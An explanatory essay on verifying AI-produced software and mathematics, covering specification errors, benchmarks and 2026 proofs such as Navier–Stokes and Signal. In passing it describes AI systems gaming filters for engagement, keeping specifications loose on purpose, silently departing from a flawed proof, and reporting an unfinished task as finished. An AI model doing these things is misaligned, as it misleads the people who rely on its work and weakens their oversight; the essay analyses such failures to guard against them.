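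A search for high-scoring replies can defeat even an accurate proxy. Suppose an automatic filter catches 99 out of 100 harmful replies, and a chatbot rewarded for keeping users talking tries 500 harmful but entertaining replies on it. If the filter's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one reply gets through is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3 percent. The filter's success rate on ordinary replies is therefore a poor guide to its reliability when the chatbot can keep trying.

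Dalrymple and colleagues reduce this pressure by requiring that an AI be able to satisfy a safety specification completely. Once a chatbot has met a limit of one complaint per 10,000 conversations, it has no reason to push complaints lower, as it would if it were instructed to minimize them. The limit is only a partial remedy, because a chatbot that can't meet it by giving good advice still has a reason to discourage complaints.

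Another idea is to forbid advice that the AI *believes* is harmful. The checker would no longer have to predict what happens to the woman, but it would have to find out what the AI believes, which is difficult when nobody understands the system's inner workings. The customer of a checkable artifact can normally ignore the AI's beliefs, but that would not be possible under this specification. An AI that wrongly believed the tablets were unnecessary would also satisfy it. And someone would still have to define harm to tell which of the AI's beliefs are about it. Dalrymple and colleagues expect similar trouble with requirements that an AI never lie or always follow instructions.

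### Ways around the missing definition

When nobody can specify a part, engineers can specify the whole system instead, as with the car that must not hit a pedestrian. Dalrymple and colleagues credit this approach to Sanjit Seshia and colleagues. The requirement for the whole car can then yield a simpler one for its parts. A car that travels at 50 km/h, takes half a second to react and slows by 7 meters per second every second needs about 21 meters to stop. Its sensors therefore have to report any solid, stationary obstacle in its lane while it is still at least 21 meters away, but they don't have to identify it as a pedestrian.

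Engineers still have to decide whether a plastic bag counts as a solid obstacle and show that the sensors meet the requirement. Parts often have no formal specification of their own, so Seshia and colleagues propose methods for automatically inferring what each part must guarantee to the others. The approach does not help much with the chatbot, because the whole system would include the user and the rest of her life, where harm is even harder to define. It can still protect against one particular harm. A pharmacy could install a dispensing machine with a proof that its program never releases more than the prescribed amount, whatever a chatbot has told the patient.

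Another approach is to use a condition that is sufficient for safety but not necessary. A health service could allow its chatbot to reply only with passages from a collection of 400 that pharmacists have approved. A short program can check that every reply is in the collection. The pharmacists still have to judge what is harmful, but they do so 400 times, before anyone relies on the advice, instead of once for every conversation. But many harmless questions go unanswered. Approval may also not be sufficient for safety, since an approved passage recommending more leafy vegetables could be risky for a patient on the blood thinner warfarin.

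Such conditions are most useful when people can list the dangers. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The manufacturer needs only a list of pathogens, not a definition of "dangerous", but the list gives no protection against a pathogen missing from it.

A customer can also leave certain decisions to people. The chatbot could hold back any reply about changing a medicine until a nurse approves it, and a proof could show that its program never sends such a reply without approval. But if the chatbot sends a million replies a day and holds back 1 percent of them, nurses who spend two minutes on each will need 333 hours a day, or about 42 eight-hour shifts. Nurses who rush would offer little protection. And no nurse would see a dangerous reply that the program failed to recognize as being about changing a medicine.

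### Using AI to find out what people want

An AI could help people discover a missing requirement instead of working around it. Ammann wants tools that help people express goals and requirements when their knowledge is tacit, incomplete or divided among several people. She also wants tools that look for unusual cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions in a specification. Both are aims of a research program that runs until the end of 2027.

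Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that an AI could generate cases in which two proposed specifications give different results. Suppose one draft of the park rule bans anything with a motor and another bans anything over 50 kg. The AI asks the park's owner about an electric toy car and a horse-drawn carriage. The owner would allow the toy but not the carriage, which favors the weight limit. The AI then looks for cases that the weight limit handles badly, and finds an ambulance and a person in an electric wheelchair. The owner adds exceptions for both, without ever having to define a vehicle.

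If each yes-or-no question in this method can rule out half of the remaining specifications, 20 answers are enough to pick one out of 2²⁰, or about a million. This works only if the right specification is among the million and the owner answers consistently. Dalrymple and colleagues point out a related difficulty with reward learning, in which an AI infers a scoring rule from evidence about what people prefer. Most sources of such evidence fit more than one rule, even with unlimited data. Similarly, two versions of the park rule could give the same result in every case the owner has seen but different results in the next one.

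The form of the examples may matter too. Polanyi recalls that the spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated to identify a suspected accomplice from photographs, but recognized him in a film of him walking about. Customers may likewise notice problems in a working prototype that they would miss in a written description of it.

The AI that chooses the examples could also deliberately keep the specification loose by not asking about cases that would lead the customer to tighten it. The customer can reduce this risk by reading the final specification and having a different AI search for counterexamples, but the two AIs may overlook the same cases.

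Better AI is likely to help most with tacit requirements, because the knowledge already exists in people's judgments. An AI can collect many more of these judgments than a human interviewer and test many more explanations of them. If Polanyi is right, no explanation will capture all of this knowledge, and people will have to keep judging the rest case by case.

When a requirement has open texture, an AI can reduce the number of surprises by thinking of more cases in advance. It may correctly predict what the park's owner would say about a new kind of vehicle, but that prediction doesn't decide the case unless the owner has agreed to be bound by it. An owner who has never weighed quiet against toy cars might not have a settled preference to predict.

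AI could also detect changes in requirements sooner and revise products faster. But it cannot stop the changes, and it may cause more, since each new E-program alters the activity it serves. AI also cannot determine whose preferences should count just by eliciting them well, such as when the park's neighbors want silence and parents want toy cars. Ammann's plan therefore includes research on how affected groups can deliberate about acceptable risks and bargain over the resulting specifications.

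## Writing the specification and testing whether it says what was meant

After people agree on what they want, someone still has to write it in a formal language, and small mistakes at this stage are easy to miss. They occur even in specifications for programs that sort numbers, although everyone knows what sorting means.

### From a request to a formula

Suppose a customer asks for a program that sorts a list of numbers. The specification writer first names the input, a list *x* of whole numbers, and the output, another list *y*. The writer then settles what the request left open, in this case that the customer wants the smallest number first and expects some lists to contain repeats. Both steps are needed before the writer can state how *y* must relate to *x*.

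The specification must require that no number in *y* is larger than the one after it, and that each number occurs in *y* exactly as often as in *x*. The counts determine which numbers *y* contains and the ordering determines where they go, so each input has exactly one acceptable output. If the customer required only the ordering, a program that always returns an empty list would pass, because an empty list has no numbers out of order. If the customer also required *y* to contain the same set of numbers as *x*, the program could still turn [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3], because a set does not record repeats. Requiring the same length as well would still allow [1, 1, 3].

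Even this specification leaves things out. It sets no limit on how long the program may take, and if the proof covers only the answers the program returns, a program that runs forever also passes. If the customer later uses the same specification to sort employees by age, it allows two 40-year-olds to swap places, which matters if the list was already in alphabetical order.

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a similar mistake in a specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the output to be in both lists and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers had labeled it "strong", but it didn't require the output to include every common element, so an empty list satisfied it. The correction changed a single symbol, from "implies" to "if and only if".

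### Ways to test a specification

Lahiri uses the term "intent formalization" for automatically translating what a user wants into specifications that a computer can check. These can be a few examples of correct outputs, conditions that a program tests whenever it runs, or logical formulas that a verifier proves for every input. The most complete specifications are written in special-purpose languages, and a tool can generate the program from them. A system called 3DGen used AI to turn the prose descriptions of 20 standard network formats into such specifications.

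The central difficulty, in Lahiri's view, is that only the user knows whether a specification is right. He recommends measuring two properties. A specification is sound if it does not reject correct results, and complete if it rejects incorrect ones. (For a proof checker, by contrast, "sound" means that it accepts nothing invalid.) Both can be estimated from known pairs of inputs and outputs before anyone has written the program. The specification should accept every known pair, and it should reject the pair when someone replaces the output with a wrong one. For the input [3, 1, 3], the attempts above and one new mistake give these results:

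| Requirement | [1, 3, 3] (correct) | [3, 1, 3] | [ ] | [1, 3] | [1, 1, 3] | Wrong outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In order | accepts | rejects | accepts | accepts | accepts | 1 of 4 |
| In order, same set | accepts | rejects | rejects | accepts | accepts | 2 of 4 |
| In order, same counts | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects | 4 of 4 |
| Each number larger than the last, same counts | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects | 4 of 4 |

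The specification in the last row mistakenly uses "less than" instead of "less than or equal to". It rejects every wrong output, but no program can satisfy it for a list with repeated elements.

These scores depend on the examples. Without [1, 3] and [1, 1, 3], the "same set" version would have looked perfect. Lahiri therefore wants the wrong outputs to resemble mistakes that people and AI systems make. When he and his colleagues applied such measurements to a collection of specifications that people had graded, they found three with the wrong label and two that copying errors had made inconsistent.

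The customer can also test the specification against whole programs that are deliberately wrong, such as one that returns its input unchanged, one that drops repeats, and one that correctly sorts only lists of up to a hundred numbers. If a verifier can prove that any of them meets the specification, the specification is too loose.

Another check is whether the specification's assumptions make it trivial to satisfy. If a sorting specification applies only to lists already in order, a program that leaves the list unchanged satisfies it. If no list meets the assumptions, every program satisfies the specification. Finding one realistic input that meets all the assumptions rules out the second problem but not the first, so the customer also has to check whether the assumptions cover the inputs that will occur in practice.

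Someone can also translate the specification back into plain language for the customer to compare with the original request. This would expose a specification that puts the largest number first. But "the output contains the same elements, in order" is a fair translation of both the "same set" and "same counts" versions, so a customer who approved that sentence would not know which one they were getting.

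Concrete cases avoid this ambiguity. Like the AI in the park rule example, a system called TiCoder looks for inputs on which candidates disagree, but its candidates are programs. For a request to find the shared elements of two lists, TiCoder might show the user the lists [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] with the output [2, 2]. If the user rejects that output, TiCoder discards the candidates that keep repeats. In an experiment Lahiri reports, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84 percent of the time with TiCoder and 40 percent without it. The experiment was small and used benchmark problems, and generating many candidates takes a lot of computation for large programs.

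### How often models and people get it right

AI models can write useful specifications, but many that they write are too loose. Lahiri describes a test on Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from large Java projects, in which conditions written by language models caught one bug in eight. An established tool had missed some of these bugs. GPT-4's conditions scored much higher for soundness and completeness than GPT-3.5's, which suggests better models write better specifications.

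*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) measured this more directly on 189 Lean programming tasks. The best model wrote a specification that was both sound and complete for only about half of them. The models tested are more than a year old, so current ones may do considerably better.

Translating mathematics raises the same problem on a larger scale. Autoformalization is the machine translation of ordinary-language statements or proofs into a formal language. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had autoformalized 26 mathematics textbooks, producing about 45,000 verified Lean declarations. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) quotes Lean users who read the results. One looked at a book in which Meta claimed to have formalized 56 percent of the target statements, and could not find a single formalized statement without a fatal error. Another found that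 in algebraic geometry the system had proved only what was already in Lean's standard mathematical library. These comments are about individual books and do not cover all 26. Meta had checked whether the translations were faithful, but it relied mainly on other AI systems to do so.

People who review specifications also make mistakes. The best-known experiments on this concern temporal logics, which describe how a system must behave over time. In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues studied linear temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. Over two years, they ran three written surveys and one round in which people explained their reasoning aloud. Students and researchers translated formulas into English and English into formulas, and judged whether sequences of events satisfied a formula. Both groups made similar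 mistakes, most often when writing formulas.

One common mistake was to leave out "always". Without it, a formula for "if the loading door is open, the alarm sounds" applies only to the first moment, so an alarm that did not respond to the door after that would still satisfy the formula. Some readers also did not realize that, in this logic, "the valve stays open until the air reaches −23 °C" requires the air to reach −23 °C at some point.

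In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023), Siu, Leahy and Mann tested whether people can tell if a finished specification is good enough. Signal temporal logic, or STL, adds measured quantities and time limits, such as "within ten seconds", to temporal logic. The researchers asked 62 people, some of them familiar with formal methods, to judge whether sets of STL constraints would keep an agent out of harm and let it complete its task in a simple game of capture the flag. The participants were right 45 percent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. They tended to approve the specifications, which made them more accurate on valid ones and less accurate on invalid ones. They were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, and those who knew formal methods were especially prone to overconfidence.

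This tendency to approve is a serious weakness in a reviewer who has to catch bad specifications. The result does not transfer directly to the sorting example, which involves no timing and is much easier to read. It also can't be compared with the TiCoder figures, because the tasks were different. Still, it is a reason to ask reviewers to decide individual cases as well as approve formulas.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

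In mathematics, the specification is the statement of the theorem, and the artifact is its proof. In September 2026, a celebrated AI proof showed that the statement can differ from what mathematicians wanted, and that the formal proof can differ from the written one.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars to anyone who settled whether a smooth flow can break down, with its speed becoming infinite at some point. On September 8, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal AI system had proved that such a breakdown can happen, and presented a written proof and a formalization in Lean. Quanta Magazine reported that 10,000 AI agents had worked on the problem and that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes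 proof* reported that formalizing and verifying the argument took another 17 hours with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model.

The official problem statement was looser than what most specialists had in mind. OpenAI's proof uses the statement's option C, in which an external force acts on the fluid. Howlett explains in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most experts were interested in a fluid that breaks down without such a force. Three other mathematicians soon proved that OpenAI's breakdown disappears when the force is removed, so OpenAI's method cannot settle the unforced case. The mathematician Diego Córdoba points out that every known fluid is subject to some external force, but the one in this proof is contrived and unlike anything in nature.

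The AI therefore solved the problem as written, and Lean could not detect that many mathematicians had wanted something else. The official statement had been public for 26 years, and experts knew about the force option, but few had considered that the equations might break down only with a force.

The second mismatch took longer to find. Bastounis and colleagues compared the written proof with the Lean code and described two places where they differ. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* ("Formula and code do not match") reported that the team noticed the discrepancy only after two weeks of detailed checking and that OpenAI confirmed it.

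One of the differences concerns Lemma 8.6, which bounds the solution of a certain equation in terms of the function that the equation starts from. To control *m* derivatives of the solution, the written proof uses *m* + 4 derivatives of that function, while the closest Lean theorem uses *m* + 5, so the Lean result is weaker. Both proofs split the function into waves and sum a series over their frequencies. The terms shrink like the inverse cube of the frequency in the written proof and like the inverse fourth power in Lean, and this faster decrease requires the extra derivative.

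The other difference is in inequality 10.19, a step in showing that two solutions must be identical. The written bound depends on the size of the difference between the two velocities. The Lean bound also depends on how sharply that difference varies from place to place, and the Lean code derives it by a different argument. The Lean result is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment rather than almost every moment.

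Such differences arise easily because an AI system translates a proof by drafting a Lean version, using the written one as a guide, and revising it until Lean accepts it. Lean checks whether the draft proves the theorem, but nothing checks whether it follows the written argument. If the written argument contains an error, the system can get a proof accepted only by departing from that argument.

Bastounis and colleagues demonstrated this with the claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof that factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, while the original expression equals 1. The correct factorization is (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1)². When they asked the model to translate the false proof into Lean, it returned a valid proof with the correct factors. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation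 could have concluded that the original proof was valid.

### What the mismatch calls into question

Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. Anders Hansen, who led the study, thinks the Lean code reflects a real solution to the problem. OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. If so, Lean has checked only the proof in code, not the one written for people to read.

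The Lean proof uses only the weaker version of Lemma 8.6, so the theorem is no less certain than before, as long as the Lean statement matches the official one and the checker has no faults. But a mathematician who wants to use the stronger version for another purpose has only the written argument to rely on, and that argument still needs peer review.

This matters because mathematicians want to learn from a proof as well as know that a theorem is true. The written version is 166 pages long, and in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of the University of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Readers who struggle with a step cannot assume that Lean has confirmed it. Similarly, if an AI delivers software with a proof and a manual, a mistake in the manual can mislead users even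 if the proof covers everything the program does.

Translating the accepted Lean proof back into English would produce a new written proof, but someone would still have to check that it matches the Lean code. Checking by hand also becomes less practical as formal proofs grow. Bastounis and colleagues mention Anthropic's autoformalized proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which takes 13 million lines of Lean.

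### Why no translator can handle every text

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no AI system can always either translate a text faithfully or correctly report that no faithful translation exists. This is because a text may refer to something that does not exist, and no computer can check this in every case.

Suppose a textbook gives a rule that produces an equation for each whole number *n*, and defines *N* as the smallest *n* whose equation has no solution in whole numbers. It then sets *r* = 1/(*N* + 1) and states that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the statement makes sense only if *N* exists. If every equation has a solution, *N* does not exist, and a faithful translator should decline to translate the passage.

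To do this for every such textbook, the translator would have to decide, for every possible rule, whether *N* exists. No program can do that. The proof builds on an earlier result that no program can tell, for every equation of this kind, whether it has a solution. The task would remain impossible even with a device that could predict whether any ordinary program eventually stops. More complicated definitions make the task harder still, and there is no upper limit to the difficulty.

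Lean does not prevent the mistake. Its library function for the smallest member of a set of whole numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. For example, every equation *a* + *b* = *n* has the solution *a* = *n*, *b* = 0, so *N* does not exist. But a careless translation sets *N* to 0 and *r* to 1, and Lean accepts the algebra.

The theorem concerns a translator that must give a correct verdict on every possible text, so it does not rule out one that sometimes answers "I don't know" or asks the author to prove that *N* exists before going further. Most mathematical papers prove that the objects they define exist. The differences in the Navier–Stokes proof arose because the procedure accepted any valid proof of the theorem, not because of this kind of ambiguity. Developers could improve the procedure by also comparing each lemma in the paper with its Lean counterpart. That comparison would have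 exposed the extra derivative in Lemma 8.6, although someone would still have to judge whether the two versions of each lemma mean the same thing.

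## Producing proven software and mathematical proofs

Once people have settled on a specification, an AI can propose programs or proofs until a checker accepts one. A wrong attempt wastes only computing time, so the AI does not need to be right the first time.

### The production loop

Suppose the owner of the cold store wants a program that finds the warmest reading in a day's temperature log. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the finished product could look like this:

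```
method Warmest(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures m in a
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |a| ==> a[k] <= m
{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < |a|
    invariant 1 <= i <= |a|
    invariant m in a
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The owner approves the first four lines, and the AI may not change them. The precondition, in the `requires` line, is that the log `a` is not empty, and the program can assume this. The postcondition, in the `ensures` lines, is that the result `m` is one of the readings and that no reading is higher. The AI writes everything below. Its program goes through the log, keeps the warmest reading so far in `m`, and uses `i` to count the readings it has checked.

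A log can have any length, so the verifier cannot follow the loop pass by pass. It relies on loop invariants, which are statements that hold before and after every pass. Here they mean that `m` is the warmest of the first `i` readings. The verifier proves that this is true when the loop starts and that each pass keeps it true. It then proves that the postcondition follows once `i` reaches the end of the log. The proof about the air in the cold store used the same reasoning to get from one minute to the next.

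Suppose the AI's first attempt starts with `m := 0`. The verifier reports that it cannot prove `m in a` at the start of the loop, because the log may not contain a 0. This is a real bug, since every reading in a cold store is below zero and the program would report 0 °C every day. The AI fixes it but leaves out the last invariant. The program is now correct, but the verifier still rejects it, reporting that it cannot prove the second postcondition. This is because the verifier can use only what the invariants state about the loop. The AI adds the missing line, and the verifier accepts the program.

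Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues automated this loop in *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025). Their script gives a language model a specification with gaps for the code and the proof. The script then inserts the model's answers, checks for known tricks such as a command to skip a proof, and runs the verifier. If anything fails, the model gets the error messages and tries again, up to five times on most tasks.

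Longer proofs have to be split into lemmas, smaller statements that the AI proves separately. Mathematicians often plan this with a "blueprint", which the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes as a map of every statement in a proof and how the statements depend on one another. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports that AI agents proved about 5,100 theorems about encryption code in 125,000 lines, with only 14 proofs longer than 500 lines. Splitting can succeed where more computing time does not. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026) had two models verify the same library. More solver time did not settle the hardest step, but both models got past it by breaking it up.

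The loop also needs a rule for stopping without a proof. Sun and colleagues' system, CryptoProver, ends an attempt when the budget runs out, which doesn't show whether a proof exists. It also stops if it finds a machine-checked counterexample, an input for which the program violates its specification. The customer then knows that either the program or the specification is wrong. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) lets AI agents submit a proof that no program could satisfy a specification, which exposed several mistakes that human reviewers had missed.

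### Automated verifiers and proof assistants

Dafny is an automated verifier, as is Verus, which checks Rust programs. These tools translate a program and its annotations into logical formulas and pass them to a solver, which searches for a proof automatically. In the example above, the AI only had to supply the invariants. But when the solver fails, it is often unclear whether the statement is false, an annotation is missing or the solver needed more time. The trusted base also includes the solver and the translation into formulas, which are much larger than the kernel of a proof assistant.

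With Lean or Rocq, the AI has to write more of the proof itself, but it can see after each step what remains to be proved. Lean's library, Mathlib, covers much of mathematics, so a proof about encryption can use existing theorems in number theory. De Moura, who created Lean, says that every AI system that has solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems with formal proofs used Lean.

An automated verifier takes less work for ordinary code that handles lists and arithmetic, while a proof assistant is better for code that depends on deep mathematics or for customers who want to trust as little as possible. The two kinds of tool are becoming more alike. Lean's `grind` command now uses techniques from solvers, and Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, lists Velvet, a verifier for ordinary step-by-step programs, among the tools released for Lean in October 2025.

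### What models could prove in 2025 and 2026

Bursuc and colleagues' benchmark from September 2025 contains 12,504 specifications: 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. They come from programming exercises, earlier benchmarks and the documentation of mathematical software, and AI translated many of them from one language to another. After filtering out faulty tasks, the researchers tested nine models. Together, the models solved 82.2 percent of the tasks in Dafny, 44.2 percent in Verus and 26.8 percent in Lean. These figures count a task as solved if at least one model solved it, so they are higher than any single model's results.

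The researchers suggest that models scored lowest in Lean because the Lean code they are trained on is mainly mathematical proofs, not proofs about programs. Verus is harder than Dafny partly because Rust's numbers have a fixed size, so the AI also has to prove that no calculation overflows. On a set of Lean tasks based on NumPy, a library for numerical computing, the nine models together solved only 7.6 percent. Those tasks used a Lean feature that was still new.

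In some of the successes, the models proved something other than what the task's author intended. In a hand-checked sample of solved tasks, about 9 percent of the specifications were too weak and another 15 percent were poor translations.

Bursuc and colleagues also reran DafnyBench, an older test in which a model adds missing annotations to 782 finished programs. The best model succeeded on 89 percent of them, up from 68 percent in June 2024, and all the models combined succeeded on 96 percent.

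*AlgoVeri* (2026) made the comparison between languages fairer by setting the same classical algorithms in all three. Its tasks are harder, so the lower scores do not mean that models got worse:

| Language | 2025 benchmark, best single model | 2025 benchmark, any of nine models | Classical algorithms, Gemini 3 Flash | Classical algorithms, GPT-5.3 Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% | 40.3% | 42.9% |
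| Verus | 30.9% | 44.2% | 24.7% | 11.7% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% | 7.8% | 11.7% |

By August 2026, researchers were testing agents on whole projects. One test, Vero, consists of 43 Lean projects based on real software, averaging 63 specifications each. The agents had 90 minutes per project to write the code and prove every specification. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, finished 27 projects. Ten of the others were not finished by any agent in any version of the test.

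The same agent proved 87.3 percent of the individual specifications. If its failures had been spread at random, it would have finished a 63-specification project about once in 5,000 attempts (0.873⁶³). The failures were therefore concentrated in certain projects. Ye and colleagues found that these projects needed chains of lemmas shared by many specifications, while the agents tended to work on each specification separately. In the projects that agents finished, lemmas they had written themselves made up nearly three-quarters of the proof text.

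Letting agents choose the code sometimes helped them prove more specifications. In five cases, an agent replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler one, and then proved all 250 specifications instead of 201. The simpler programs were correct but less efficient, which the specifications allowed. Stronger models have come out since and would probably finish more of the projects.

### Signal and other large programs

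Sun and colleagues report that their AI tool, CryptoProver, verified curve25519-dalek, a library of cryptographic arithmetic used by the messaging app Signal, in 11.4 hours for $466.99. Inc. Russia made the broader claim that the tool had verified Signal's protocol, and reported that the same job had taken three specialists five months.

People had already supplied the specifications of the library's public functions, a collection of trusted facts, and the order in which to prove things. The five months are calendar time, not hours worked, and Sun and colleagues say the two figures are not directly comparable. The price they report also excludes development. Running an earlier version of the system on an easier form of the task had cost $1,452, and its failures shaped the final design.

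The result still saves a lot of labor. A second model completed the same task in 62.3 hours for $857. The surrounding software mattered as much as the model, because a run of the first model without it cost $1,117 and ended with a report that the task was finished, though seven errors remained. The proof shows that the library computes what its specifications require, but not that the cryptography is secure or that an attacker cannot learn secrets by timing the program.

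Google DeepMind verified much more of Signal in November 2026. Its AlphaProof Code system took four weeks to prove security properties of Signal's core cryptographic code, such as the protection of messages sent before and after someone temporarily compromises a phone. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), human experts reviewed every specification and the roughly 1 percent of the code that the agents had flagged. As a test, the researchers put back two bugs that Signal had fixed, and both times the system proved that the altered code was insecure.

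The proof covers the compiled program that runs on a phone's processor, so a compiler error could not go undetected. Including the compiled program made the work much larger. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports 1.2 million lines of Lean for the reasoning about the protocol and 5.3 million for the proof that the processor instructions match it. DeepMind is publishing the specifications and the proof, so outsiders can check them. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* notes that the work did not cover the whole app, that DeepMind has not disclosed the cost, and that Signal's earlier verification work sped up the analysis.

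Other large projects also needed a lot of human direction. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how two researchers used agents to verify xv6, a small operating system, in 102 days. The agents worked for 2,153 hours, and the researchers typed 6,058 prompts, about 59 a day. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that agents wrote and proved, but some of it was still wrong. One encoder worked for only one choice of parameters, and a routine passed every proof even though it derived keys in the wrong order.

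### Using the old program as the specification

Writing specifications is slow, but a customer who wants to move an old program into a new language can use the old program as the specification. The new program has to give the same result as the old one for every input.

Suppose the cold store has an old C program that looks for the warmest reading but starts from 0. A faithful translation into Rust also has to start from 0, and it will report 0 °C every day just as the old program did. The proof uses an invariant linking the two programs, which states that after `i` readings, `m` has the same value in both. The values start equal and each pass keeps them equal, so the results are equal. If the AI reorganizes the program, for example by storing the readings in a different structure, it needs a more complicated invariant.

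C and Rust may also handle the same calculation differently. If a sum of readings grows too large for a signed integer, the C standard does not define what happens, while Rust either stops the program or wraps around to a negative number, depending on the settings. The customer has to exclude such inputs or decide what the new program should do with them. The checker also needs a mathematical model of both languages.

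Some translators, such as the C compiler CompCert, have a machine-checked proof that, for every program they translate, the output behaves as the source program requires. Nobody can yet prove anything similar about a language model, so each of its translations needs its own proof. Having another model compare the original and the translation is a poor substitute. Bursuc and colleagues did this for the specifications they translated, and still found the 15 percent of poor translations mentioned above.

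A customer who doesn't want to keep an old program's mistakes can go back to the document the program was based on. *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how Microsoft engineers turn the algorithm in a published standard into a formal specification and prove that new Rust code satisfies it.

### The Stacks Project and the Riemann Hypothesis

The largest AI-produced proofs are in mathematics. Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days of largely unsupervised work, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, said the proof relies on no assumptions beyond the axioms of mathematics.

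The de Bruijn factor is the ratio of a formal proof's length to the length of the human proof (the blog Computational Complexity, 2026). Andrew Wiles's original proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 129 pages, and the Lean version has 13 million lines, or about 100,000 lines per page of the original. Much of the Lean version is probably background that Wiles could cite but Lean's library did not yet contain.

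Axiom Math, a California startup, tackled that kind of background by translating into Lean the Stacks Project, an online reference work on algebraic geometry and related fields that the mathematician Johan de Jong started in 2005. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that Axiom's agents turned its roughly 7,654 pages into about 16 million lines of Lean, or some 2,100 per page. Axiom gave the agents a loose hierarchy, and they found tasks to work on in parallel.

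These figures come from Axiom. Lean's acceptance shows that the theorems follow from the definitions in the code, but experts still have to compare those definitions and the theorem statements with the originals. Meta's textbook translations contained definitions or statements that did not match the originals, including in algebraic geometry.

The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis has much stronger outside confirmation. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured where a certain function equals zero. The locations of these zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the hypothesis with the company's AI model Claude. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no proof that people can read. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved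 Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge is not yet expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that he said his own summary of them "might make zero sense".

A day later, Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative certified that the statement and proof were correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) says that members of the two communities had run the proof through several independently written checkers. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

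The statement was easy to confirm because other people had written it before the proof existed. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal version of the hypothesis for Mathlib. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's version. The certificate covers the classical hypothesis, while Alpöge also claims a more general one. The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its million-dollar prize. Its rules call for publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

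### Why mathematics moved faster than software

Most software has no precise statement of what it should do. In The Indian Express' *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* (2026), the computer scientist Bogdan Vasilescu says that people cannot always specify what it means for code to be correct. The Riemann Hypothesis, by contrast, can be stated in a few lines, using terms whose meaning mathematicians have agreed on for more than a century. Even in mathematics, though, the statement of a famous problem can differ from what experts wanted, as with Navier–Stokes.

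Software also depends on things that Lean's library does not describe. A number theorist can start from Mathlib, but DeepMind's team had to write Lean definitions of processor instructions, memory, system calls and Linux processes before its agents could prove anything about Signal.

Developers also had more material for training and testing models on mathematics than on program verification. Bursuc and colleagues counted more than 100,000 theorems in benchmarks for theorem proving, while the largest benchmarks for verifying programs had fewer than 1,000 examples.

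Unlike a theorem, a program can change after it is proved correct, and an update can break the proof even if the new code is correct. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes proofs about another part of Signal's code that run automatically after every change and alert the engineers when one fails. Sun and colleagues say it is still unclear whether AI-written proofs will be easy to maintain in this way.

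This helps explain why so many of the software successes of 2026 are in cryptography. Cryptographic algorithms, unlike a photo-sharing app, have published standards, rely on well-understood mathematics and change slowly. CryptoProver needed 15 minutes and $4.14 to prove that an existing implementation of the ChaCha20 cipher follows its standard, but people had first turned that standard into a formal specification.

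### Companies selling verification

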